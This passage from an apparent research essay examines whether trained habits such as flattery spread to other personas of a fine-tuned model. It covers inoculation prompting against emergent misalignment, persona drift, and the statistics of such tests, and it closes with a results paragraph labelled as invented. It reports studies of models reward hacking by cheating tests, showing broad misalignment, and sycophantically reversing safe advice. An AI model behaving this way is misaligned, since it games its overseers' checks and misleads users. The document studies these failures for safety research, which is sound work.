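Here *t* is a test prompt, *h* the activations at the last token before the answer, and μ the average of these activations over the training examples. The Spearman correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 in the 7B model and 0.77 in a 14B model. With similarity between the texts of the prompts instead, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51.

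These results bear on which bystanders a habit will spread to. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the trained persona was from the default. Kwon and colleagues instead measured how far each test prompt was from the training context, and found that closer prompts brought out more of the behaviour. But they correlated similarity with the raw rate of the behaviour, without subtracting the untrained model's rate. Some of their prompts ask for bad advice, which alone may make those prompts score high on both measures. The study covers only one family of models and two behaviours.

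The method could still supply a positive control. After training, researchers can rank a large pool of personas by similarity to the training context and test the closest ones. These personas would have to supplement the bystanders chosen beforehand, because the ranking uses the trained model.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* has a good example of testing near misses. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried to make an unwanted trait appear only with a training prompt plus a password. They tested nine wrong passwords and three altered versions of the right one, and for each set-up reported whichever of the twelve brought out the trait most. Even these worst cases produced much less of the trait than the correct password. The correct password is the positive control, and the altered versions are about as close to the training context as a prompt can be without matching it.

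### Less learning, or learning tied to a prompt

Inoculation prompting raises the same problem more sharply. If a trait is rare once developers remove the prompt that asked for it, either the model learned less of the trait, or it learned the trait and tied it to the prompt. A test without the prompt gives the same low rate in both cases.

The two papers called *Inoculation Prompting* favour the first explanation. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They argue that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, so the model has little to learn about it.

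They also tried this with personas, first teaching Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals as Alice and in Spanish as Bob, then training it on capitalised Spanish under one of the two names. After the training as Bob, a neutral prompt made capitalised English much more probable than Spanish. Bob already spoke Spanish, so the model only had to learn the capitals, and the capitals spread. Training as Alice protected less well against the spread of capitals. A bystander can therefore stay free of a habit because the trained persona already had it, which is another reason to measure the trained persona before training.

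The two explanations make different predictions.

| Experiment | If the model learned less | If the trait is tied to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the training prompt in the test | The trait is little more common than in the untrained model | The trait returns |
| Train with a fixed prompt unrelated to the trait | The trait spreads as usual | The trait is rare without that prompt |
| Train with many rewordings instead of one prompt | The protection remains | The protection weakens |

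Unrelated prompts gave little protection in the original studies. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on programs that cheat their tests and found that instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" protected much less than instructions asking for the cheating. Prompts that drew more of the bad behaviour from the untrained model also tended to protect better, with a correlation between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five cases. They could not calculate a correlation in the fifth because no prompt made the untrained model cheat.

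Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, disputed how much of the protection comes from learning less. They repeated and extended seven experiments from the two papers. In several of these, training with an irrelevant fixed sentence, such as a fact about Venus, was enough to suppress a trait when the sentence was removed. With insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, and replacing the inoculation prompt with many rewordings of it removed its protection.

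The evidence was mixed. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts suppressed neither trait. In the one with French and playful answers, thousands of rewordings brought back most of the French, which the researchers wanted to keep, and only a little of the playfulness. Riché and Warncke conclude that part of the published effect comes from the change of prompt between training and testing, but they can't say how much. They mostly used smaller models and trained one model per condition.

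Later evidence is also mixed. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), which drew each example's prompt at random from a small bank, smaller banks protected better, as one would expect if a constant prompt gives the model an easier cue to tie the trait to. By contrast, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts describing the trait protected better than placebo prompts. It also reports that part of the protection remained when the test included the training prompt, whereas a trait tied only to that prompt should have returned in full. The strongest prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models.

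Wichers and colleagues got mixed results when they restored the training prompt. They compared inoculated models with ordinarily trained ones while asking both for the bad behaviour. In one of six models the inoculated version misbehaved less, which fits the idea that it had learned less of the behaviour. In two it misbehaved more, and in three there was no significant difference. Equal rates are hard to interpret because both versions may be following the request. Measuring the untrained model's rate under the same request would help to determine whether they are.

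Dubiński and colleagues have evidence that the balance depends on how surprising the training answers are. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. Under that prompt, 21.6% of its responses were misaligned when Qwen3-32B had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With its own answers, none of its responses were misaligned under two similar prompts. GPT-4.1 had less to learn from its own answers, so there was less to tie to the prompt. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

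Both processes therefore seem to occur, in proportions that depend on the model, the data and the prompt. In the insecure-code experiments by Tan and colleagues, they may have affected different traits. Without the training prompt, the models still wrote insecure code, so that habit was not tied to the prompt, but their broader misalignment mostly disappeared. This is possibly because tying behaviour to a prompt weakens the broader effects of training before it weakens the behaviour in the examples.

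A developer who wants only the merchant to mention goblins wants the model to learn a habit and tie it to one prompt. People who use inoculation prompting worry about this same outcome. Unchanged bystanders are evidence of it if the matched rate is high, but if the matched rate is low, the model may have learned very little.

### How the tie leaks

Researchers have tried to tie behaviour more tightly to a cue by using cues that ordinary conversations don't contain. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented "quarantine" token to contain risky behaviour. Telling the fine-tuned model that it was "in quarantine mode" still made misaligned answers more common. Ordinary synonyms for the token and negations of the prompt often had a similar effect, though the size of the effect varied widely between runs.

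*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the inoculation prompt with an adapter that carries the unwanted trait during training. The researchers tested prompts that use words associated with the trait without requesting it, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" and a remark that good and evil are hard to define. The basic adapter leaked substantially less than inoculation prompting. One small rise in the trait under the second kind of prompt also appeared in the model without fine-tuning, so the researchers didn't count it as a leak.

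Any bystander test used to claim containment should include prompts like these. For the merchant persona, they might be "You are not a merchant" and "You are a historian of medieval merchants". If the historian flatters and the counselor doesn't, the flattery may depend more on the word "merchant" than on the character.

The absence of a bad habit also doesn't show that the model has a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on a maths task where the user states a wrong answer. The models needed to reject that answer and give the right one, but inoculation rarely got them to do so. A counselor that stops confirming wrong answers may have started avoiding the subject, so researchers should also score what it does instead.

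### Tasks with tools

Most bystander tests use short chats, but companies increasingly have models work through tasks with tools, and a null result in one setting may not hold in the other. Dubiński and colleagues recount that MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to reward hack. Misalignment then disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tasks with tools.

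Personas can also weaken when the setting changes. A small study from May 2026 used three publicly released models that Maiya and colleagues had fine-tuned into characters, such as a sarcastic one and a poetic one. No system prompt described the character, because it was trained into the weights. The study tested whether a classifier could identify the character from chat answers, and then from emails the same models wrote while using tools to complete a task.

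The classifier's macro-F1 score fell from 0.86–0.94 in chat to 0.29–0.55 in the emails. A perfect score is 1, and guessing among the eleven characters would give about 0.09, so the characters had weakened but not disappeared. Part of the fall may be because the classifier was trained on chat answers, or because even a sarcastic person may write a plain email. Having the models write emails in an ordinary chat would have separated the effect of the tools from that of the email format, but the study didn't do this.

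Suppose the counselor writes twenty emails with tools and flatters nobody. The merchant should write the same emails. If the merchant doesn't flatter anyone either, the test shows that the habit is weak in emails, but not whether the merchant prompt confined it.

### Long conversations

A system prompt can also have less effect as a conversation goes on. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, and ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The answers became less faithful to the character and more like those of the same model with no persona. Faithfulness fell more when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they interviewed the character. Even the longest dialogues were well within the amount of text each model can process, so the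 change did not happen because the beginning was cut off.

The change also affected safety. The characters at first complied with more harmful requests than the ordinary assistant did, but they refused more of them as the dialogue went on.

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar convergence between characters built on one model. A sceptical character added warnings to its advice, such as to document a coworker's behaviour before going to a manager, but its core advice was the same as another character's. Differences that seem clear in the opening turns may disappear when the topic changes.

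A bystander test late in a conversation may therefore be a test of the default persona. Suppose the merchant's training raised the counselor's flattery to 30% but left the default at 5%. If three-fifths of the answers after 80 rounds come from the default, the measured rate is

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

and if the counselor has reverted completely, it is 5%. The spillover seems to have vanished, although a new conversation with the counselor would show it again. The error runs the other way if the default was the trained persona. A counselor that started out unaffected would then seem to acquire the habit as the conversation went on.

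A method from Luz de Araujo and colleagues would help detect this. They recorded each dialogue once, cut it off at ten points from the empty start to the full length, and added the test questions after each cut. In a bystander test, the model should receive the same recorded dialogue before and after training, preferably one the original model produced. Otherwise the trained model's earlier flattery could encourage more of it later. At each cut, researchers would also ask the questions with no persona and score how far the counselor is still in character. Once the counselor's answers match those of the model without a persona, they should count as answers from the default.

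## What should a report contain, and with what uncertainty?

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to flatter customers when it plays a merchant, then ask 15 bystander personas 100 questions each. They have 1,500 answers, but their sample size for a claim about other personas in general is 15. Answers from the same persona usually resemble each other more than answers from different personas do, so the hundredth answer from one bystander adds little evidence about untested personas.

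### How much 1,500 answers are worth

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. For *m* answers per persona,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the within-persona correlation. It is 0 if answers from the same persona are no more alike than any others, and 1 if each persona always behaves the same way. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 1,500 answers are worth about 72 independent ones.

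If the average flattery rate is 30%, a correlation of 0.2 means that the personas' true rates have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, which is not extreme. Treating all the answers as independent would give a 95% margin of error of 2.3 points, but with 72 effective answers the margin is 10.6 points.

Asking 200 questions per persona raises the effective number of answers only from 72 to 74, and no number of questions can raise it above 15/0.2 = 75. Thirty personas with 50 questions each also produce 1,500 answers, but their effective number is 139.

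Even a tiny correlation matters when groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. At that size, a correlation of 0.01 would cut the effective number of questions by a factor of almost ten.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors that account for groups of related questions with standard errors that ignore them. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On another reading test it was only 1.10 times as large, so researchers have to measure the effect in their own data. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger, unseen population, and researchers must make the same assumption about the personas in a bystander test.

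Psychologists met this problem decades ago in experiments on words. An experiment might find that people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, using an analysis that allowed for variation between people but not between words. The result would then apply to new readers of those 40 words, but not necessarily to other nouns and verbs. Clark criticised this practice in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", and *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers and colleagues, 1999) credits his critique with a profound effect on later analyses. In simulations, *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson) found that tests allowing for only one source of variation could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at 10 or more times the intended rate. If the intended rate were 5%, the actual rate would be at least 50%.

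The simplest remedy is to average the change over each persona's questions and treat the 15 averages as the data. If they have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of their mean is 12/√15 = 3.1 points. The 95% margin is 2.14 times that, or 6.6 points (2.14 replaces the usual 1.96 because there are only 15 values).

This margin applies to other personas only if the researchers drew the 15 at random. Zhao and colleagues held out 1,000 questions for the goblin test, so 17 test prompts could yield 17,000 answers. If answers under the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2, those 17,000 would give about as much information as 85 independent answers. But Zhao and colleagues chose the prompts themselves, so we can't calculate how a different choice would have changed the 39.4% average.

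### When the count is zero

The usual standard error for a rate, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is zero when no answer shows the behaviour, as if there were no uncertainty at all. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that would still produce no cases 5% of the time. This is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| No cases among | The true figure could be as high as |
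|---|---|
| 100 answers from one persona | 3% of that persona's answers |
| 15 personas | 18% of the persona population |
| 59 personas | 5% of the persona population |
| 299 personas | 1% of the persona population |

*Upper limits at 95% confidence, for randomly drawn answers or personas.*

If none of the 15 bystanders flatters anyone, a researcher who pools the 1,500 answers will report an upper bound of 0.2% on the rate of flattery. That bound is weak evidence about the untested personas. If 36 of the 200 characters on a site had learned to flatter, a random sample of 15 would still miss all of them about one time in 20.

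The sample may also include affected personas that go undetected. A persona that flatters in 1% of its answers has a 37% chance of producing no flattery in 100 answers.

In their reinforcement learning experiment, Zhao and colleagues report several reward hacking rates as 0.0 ± 0.0. The second number is the standard deviation between training runs, so a zero there shows only that every run had the same result. The test had 150 problems, and finding no reward hacking in 150 answers is consistent with a true rate of up to 2%. The only non-zero rate with the persona-preserving penalty, 0.2 ± 0.4, matches a single hacked answer across three runs.

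### Personas, questions and training runs

A claim about the effect of training a merchant persona to flatter also applies to training runs beyond those tested. In one experiment, training on the same data produced some models that never claimed to be Hitler and others that did so up to 90% of the time. Testing fifteen bystanders on one trained model can show how that model varies across personas, but not what a second run would produce.

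One way to calculate an interval for data with several levels is to resample the data at each level. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) draws whole groups of results at random, allowing repeats, then draws cases within each group the same way and recalculates the statistic. It does this 2,000 times. For bystanders, the groups would be personas and the cases would be the questions each persona is asked. The middle 95% of the recalculated averages would form the interval.

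Costa and Vicente resample their 100 personas and the repeated answers separately, then combine the two standard errors. Researchers with several training runs could do the same for personas and runs:

total standard error = √(SE²ₚₑᵣₛₒₙₐₛ + SE²ᵣᵤₙₛ)

If the two parts are 5 and 4 points, the total is 6.4.

Resampling works poorly with few units. Based on simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against resampled intervals for samples under 100, and its accompanying software reports no statistics for samples under 15. *MisleadQA* (2026), a study of how misleading context affects models, requires at least 20 separate groups to include a model in its analysis. A set of 15 bystanders is at or below each of these thresholds, so the calculation with one change per persona is safer.

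Resampling three training runs with replacement gives only ten different combinations, so it is better to print all three results. A 95% margin based on three runs is also very wide, at 4.3 standard errors. When Zhao and colleagues tried inoculation prompting, the reward hacking rate without a system prompt averaged 23.3%, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points. The margin is 4.3 × 17.4/√3 = 43 points, so the average over many runs could be anywhere from zero to about two-thirds.

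Asking the same questions before and after training narrows the interval at no cost. As Miller explains,

Var(after − before) = Var(after) + Var(before) − 2 Cov(after, before)

If some questions invite flattery and others don't, a persona's scores on the same questions before and after training will tend to be correlated. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the change is half what it would be with two separate sets of questions.

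Asking each question more than once also reduces uncertainty. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The researcher should average each question's answers before computing the interval, because counting every answer as a new question makes the interval too narrow.

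Some personas need more questions than others. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that some combinations of model and task give consistent results after a few observations, while others need many more. It proposes a Bayesian method that keeps sampling until the estimate is precise enough. Basing the stopping rule on precision matters in a bystander test because researchers who stop as soon as the counselor's rate looks low will underestimate it.

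### Fifteen comparisons at once

Suppose training changed none of the 15 bystanders, and the researchers test each one separately with a 5% false-positive rate. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each persona's *p*-value would have to be below 0.0033. Holm's method also keeps the overall rate at 5% but detects more real changes. It sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. With three tests and *p*-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.03, one change is significant under Bonferroni and all three are under Holm.

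Researchers can also limit how many tests need a multiple-comparison correction by choosing a few primary comparisons. *MisleadQA* names two, gives each a 97.5% interval instead of the usual 95%, and labels every other interval exploratory. In a bystander study, the primary comparisons could be the average change and the change in one especially important persona, such as the default.

A report should name the worst bystander, since one badly affected persona may matter more than a small average change. But researchers pick that persona because its measured rate is the highest, so the rate tends to be too high. If 15 personas all have a true flattery rate of 5% and each answers 100 questions, the highest measured rate will average about 9%. The report should therefore measure the worst bystander again on fresh questions, or give an interval wide enough to allow for the selection.

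### Showing that a change is small

"No significant change" is a weak result, because a small or noisy study will find no significant change in almost anything. To claim that a habit did not spread, researchers need to show that any spread is smaller than some stated amount.

This is called an equivalence test. Before training, the researchers choose a margin, for example 5 percentage points. After training, they calculate a 90% interval for the average change and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

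Suppose two studies, each with 15 bystanders, find an average rise of 1 point, which is not significant in either study. In the first, the standard error is 1.5 points and the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.6, so the researchers can say that the average change is below the margin. In the second, the standard error is 3 points and the interval runs from −4.3 to 6.3, which is too wide to show that the change is small.

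A test of one persona with 100 questions may be too weak for this margin, even if the persona's flattery rate doesn't change. If the rate is 5% before and after training and the two sets of answers are uncorrelated, the interval for the change is 0 ± 5.1 points. Asking the same questions both times, with the correlation of 0.5 used above, would narrow it to 0 ± 3.6 points.

The right margin depends on the behaviour. A company might accept a few more mentions of goblins per hundred answers but not even one more poisonous recipe per thousand. The average change can also be small when one persona changes a lot. If one persona rises by 60 points and the other fourteen stay the same, the average rises by only 4 points.

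### Correcting the grader's count

None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by a grading model. Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw grader scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when the grader and the human raters agreed almost perfectly. High agreement alone therefore does not justify treating the grader's scores as if humans had given them.

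Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small hand-scored sample to correct the grader's results on the full set. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = grader's rate on all answers + (human rate − grader's rate on the hand-scored answers)

Suppose the grader marks 30% of 1,000 answers from the counselor as flattering. People score 100 of those answers and mark 25 as flattering, while the grader marked 31 of the same 100. The corrected rate is 30% + (25% − 31%) = 24%. If the grader and the people disagreed on ten of the 100 answers, the 95% interval is roughly 17% to 31%. The uncorrected interval, about 27% to 33%, is narrower but excludes the corrected rate.

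Researchers need to calculate this correction separately for answers from before and after training. If the grader overcounts by 1 point before training and by 6 points after it, perhaps because the model now writes more warmly, the measured change is 5 points too high.

### What to report

A checklist in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, October 2026) covers part of what a bystander study should publish, though it is meant for social simulations, in which many personas interact, and not for fine-tuning. The researchers built personas from an American election survey and had them use an imitation of Twitter. With the full descriptions, the personas formed virtually no ties across party lines. On the same platform, after the researchers deleted the statements about party, past vote and which groups the person loved or hated, cross-party ties approached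 the rates that other studies had found on the real Twitter.

Their first recommendation is to publish every persona prompt word for word, along with the rules that produced it. They also recommend rewriting the personas in another format, citing work by Ye and colleagues in which switching a persona between prose and a bullet list changed cooperation rates by up to 76 percentage points. Their advice to test several models and to vary whatever the conclusion is about also applies to fine-tuning. For example, a claim that the trained persona affects the spread requires training several personas on the same data. The advice to keep an agent's private persona separate from its public biography has no counterpart in most bystander tests.

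A checklist for bystander studies also has to cover the training. The list below combines the items that carry over, the calculations above, and the controls from earlier sections.

1. The exact text of every prompt, including whatever the model receives when there is "no system prompt".
2. How the researchers chose each persona, its distance from the trained persona, and whether it played any part in training or in choosing the settings.
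3. Everything they excluded, with the reason and, where possible, the results.
4. The full training–evaluation grid before training, after harmless training and after the training in question, with the number of questions in each cell.
5. The worst bystander as well as the average.
6. Changes in percentage points as well as relative changes, since a relative rise like the 175% for ChatGPT's goblins can describe a very rare word.
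7. The number of training runs, the result of each, and what the error bars measure.
8. The grader's instructions and its errors on a hand-scored sample.

The harmless run in the fourth item can change a study's conclusion. *Story Imprinting* trained GPT-4.1 on stories in which characters from elite universities argued for protecting future generations and characters from other universities argued for helping people alive today. Training raised the rate at which the model chose a future-focused charity from 16.3% to 71.8%. But a control model, trained on stories that assigned the universities at random, chose one 69.2% of the time. The match between university and opinion therefore explains only 2.6 points of the 55.5-point rise. On open-ended questions, the control model stayed close to the original (27.5% and 25.2% future-focused answers), while the model trained on the matched stories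 reached 54.8%.

For the seventh item, the machine learning conference NeurIPS has a useful standard in its checklist, which Costa and Vicente include with their paper. NeurIPS asks authors to state which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. With three runs, the standard deviation is about 1.7 times the standard error, so readers who confuse the two will misjudge the uncertainty by that factor.

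### Three recent studies against the list

| Item | Zhao and colleagues | Costa and Vicente | *Story Imprinting* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts | All system prompts printed | Full example printed; the 100 personas listed in an earlier paper | Full prompts in an appendix |
| Choice of personas | No reason given for most | First 100 entries of a public collection | Characters chosen to contrast with the Assistant in manner or role |
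| Exclusions | Prompts that request the behaviour | One model, with its results; 26 invalid ratings out of about 360,000 | Replies written as story prose; counts of usable conversations given |
| Rates before training | For reinforcement learning and harmful requests, but not beside the fine-tuning averages | For all four main models | For harmful advice, task preferences and moral beliefs |
| Harmless training | No run with the target behaviour removed from the answers | Secure code for all four main models | Harmless or neutral stories in several experiments |
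| Separate bystanders | A goblin grid for some prompts; every prompt in reinforcement learning | Results pooled over personas; data in a public repository | Separate results for dismissive, sarcastic and sabotaging personas |
| Training runs | Three in the reinforcement learning test of penalty weights; number not stated for fine-tuning | One per condition, as the paper says | Two or four per dataset |
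| Uncertainty | Standard deviations for reinforcement learning; none for the fine-tuning averages | Standard errors from resampling personas and repeated answers | 95% intervals based on four runs in most experiments |
| Grading | Tests for code | Numerical ratings; GPT-4o scores the open questions | Language-model judges; the researchers read some transcripts by hand |

All three report more than is usual. Arawjo cites a count of over 400 papers on benchmarks, of which only 16% contained any statistics.

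Missing uncertainty estimates matter more for some conclusions than for others. Zhao and colleagues give no intervals for the goblin averages, but the drop from 39.4% to 4.5% under the same prompts is far too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The difference between 4.5% with their penalty and 4.0% with ordinary answers mixed into the training data is too small to rank the two methods.

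The claim that the penalty keeps the accuracy gains from reinforcement learning is less well supported than the claim about reward hacking. Under the programmer prompt, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. If the standard deviation comes from three runs, the 6.2-point gain has a 95% margin of error of 9.4 points, so the true gain could be zero. Accuracy also rose under the other prompts, but those results come from the same trained models, so they don't independently confirm the gain.

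Costa and Vicente have many personas but only one training run per condition, and they say that the intervals in their activation analysis don't cover variation between runs. Their four model families partly make up for this, because consistency fell more after insecure code than after secure code in all four. If the content of the code made no difference, the probability of all four results going in that direction would be 1 in 16. They are also unusually open about problems. For example, they report that the individual answers from their eight toxic characters are no longer available.

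The hand check in *Story Imprinting* shows why the last row of the table matters. When the researchers repeated the harmful-advice experiment with Kimi-K2.6, the judge found harmful advice even from the original model. They read some of the transcripts and found that the model had taken the insult as a rejection of its safe advice and reversed that advice to please the user. The judge was right that the advice was harmful, but the cause was sycophancy rather than the malice the stories were meant to teach.

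### A results paragraph

A report can fit the items on the list into one paragraph and a grid. In the invented example below, researchers trained a model five times on flattering answers under the merchant prompt and five times on harmless ones. They then put 200 questions to each of 24 bystanders, eight drawn at random from each of three distance bands. Before training, they had set a margin of 5 points for calling a change small.

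> The merchant flattered users in 6% of answers before training, 7% after harmless training and 61% after flattery training. The bystanders averaged 5.1%, 5.9% and 13.2%. Flattery training raised the bystanders' rate by 7.3 points more than harmless training did (95% interval 3.0 to 11.6, allowing for variation between personas and between runs), which is 0.14 of the merchant's 54-point rise. The effect was 15.0 points in the near band, 5.4 in the middle band and 1.5 in the far band. The 90% interval for the far band, −0.4 to 3.4, lies within the margin. Five of the 24 bystanders changed significantly after Holm's correction. The auctioneer was the worst affected, at 41% compared with 9% after harmless training, a difference of 32 points (Bonferroni-adjusted interval 17 to 47). Two people scored 400 answers without seeing the persona or the model version. The grader had overcounted flattery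 by 1 point before training and by 3 points after it, and we corrected all rates for this. We excluded two personas before training because the original model refused to play them. The appendix gives every prompt and the rates for each persona and run.

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*
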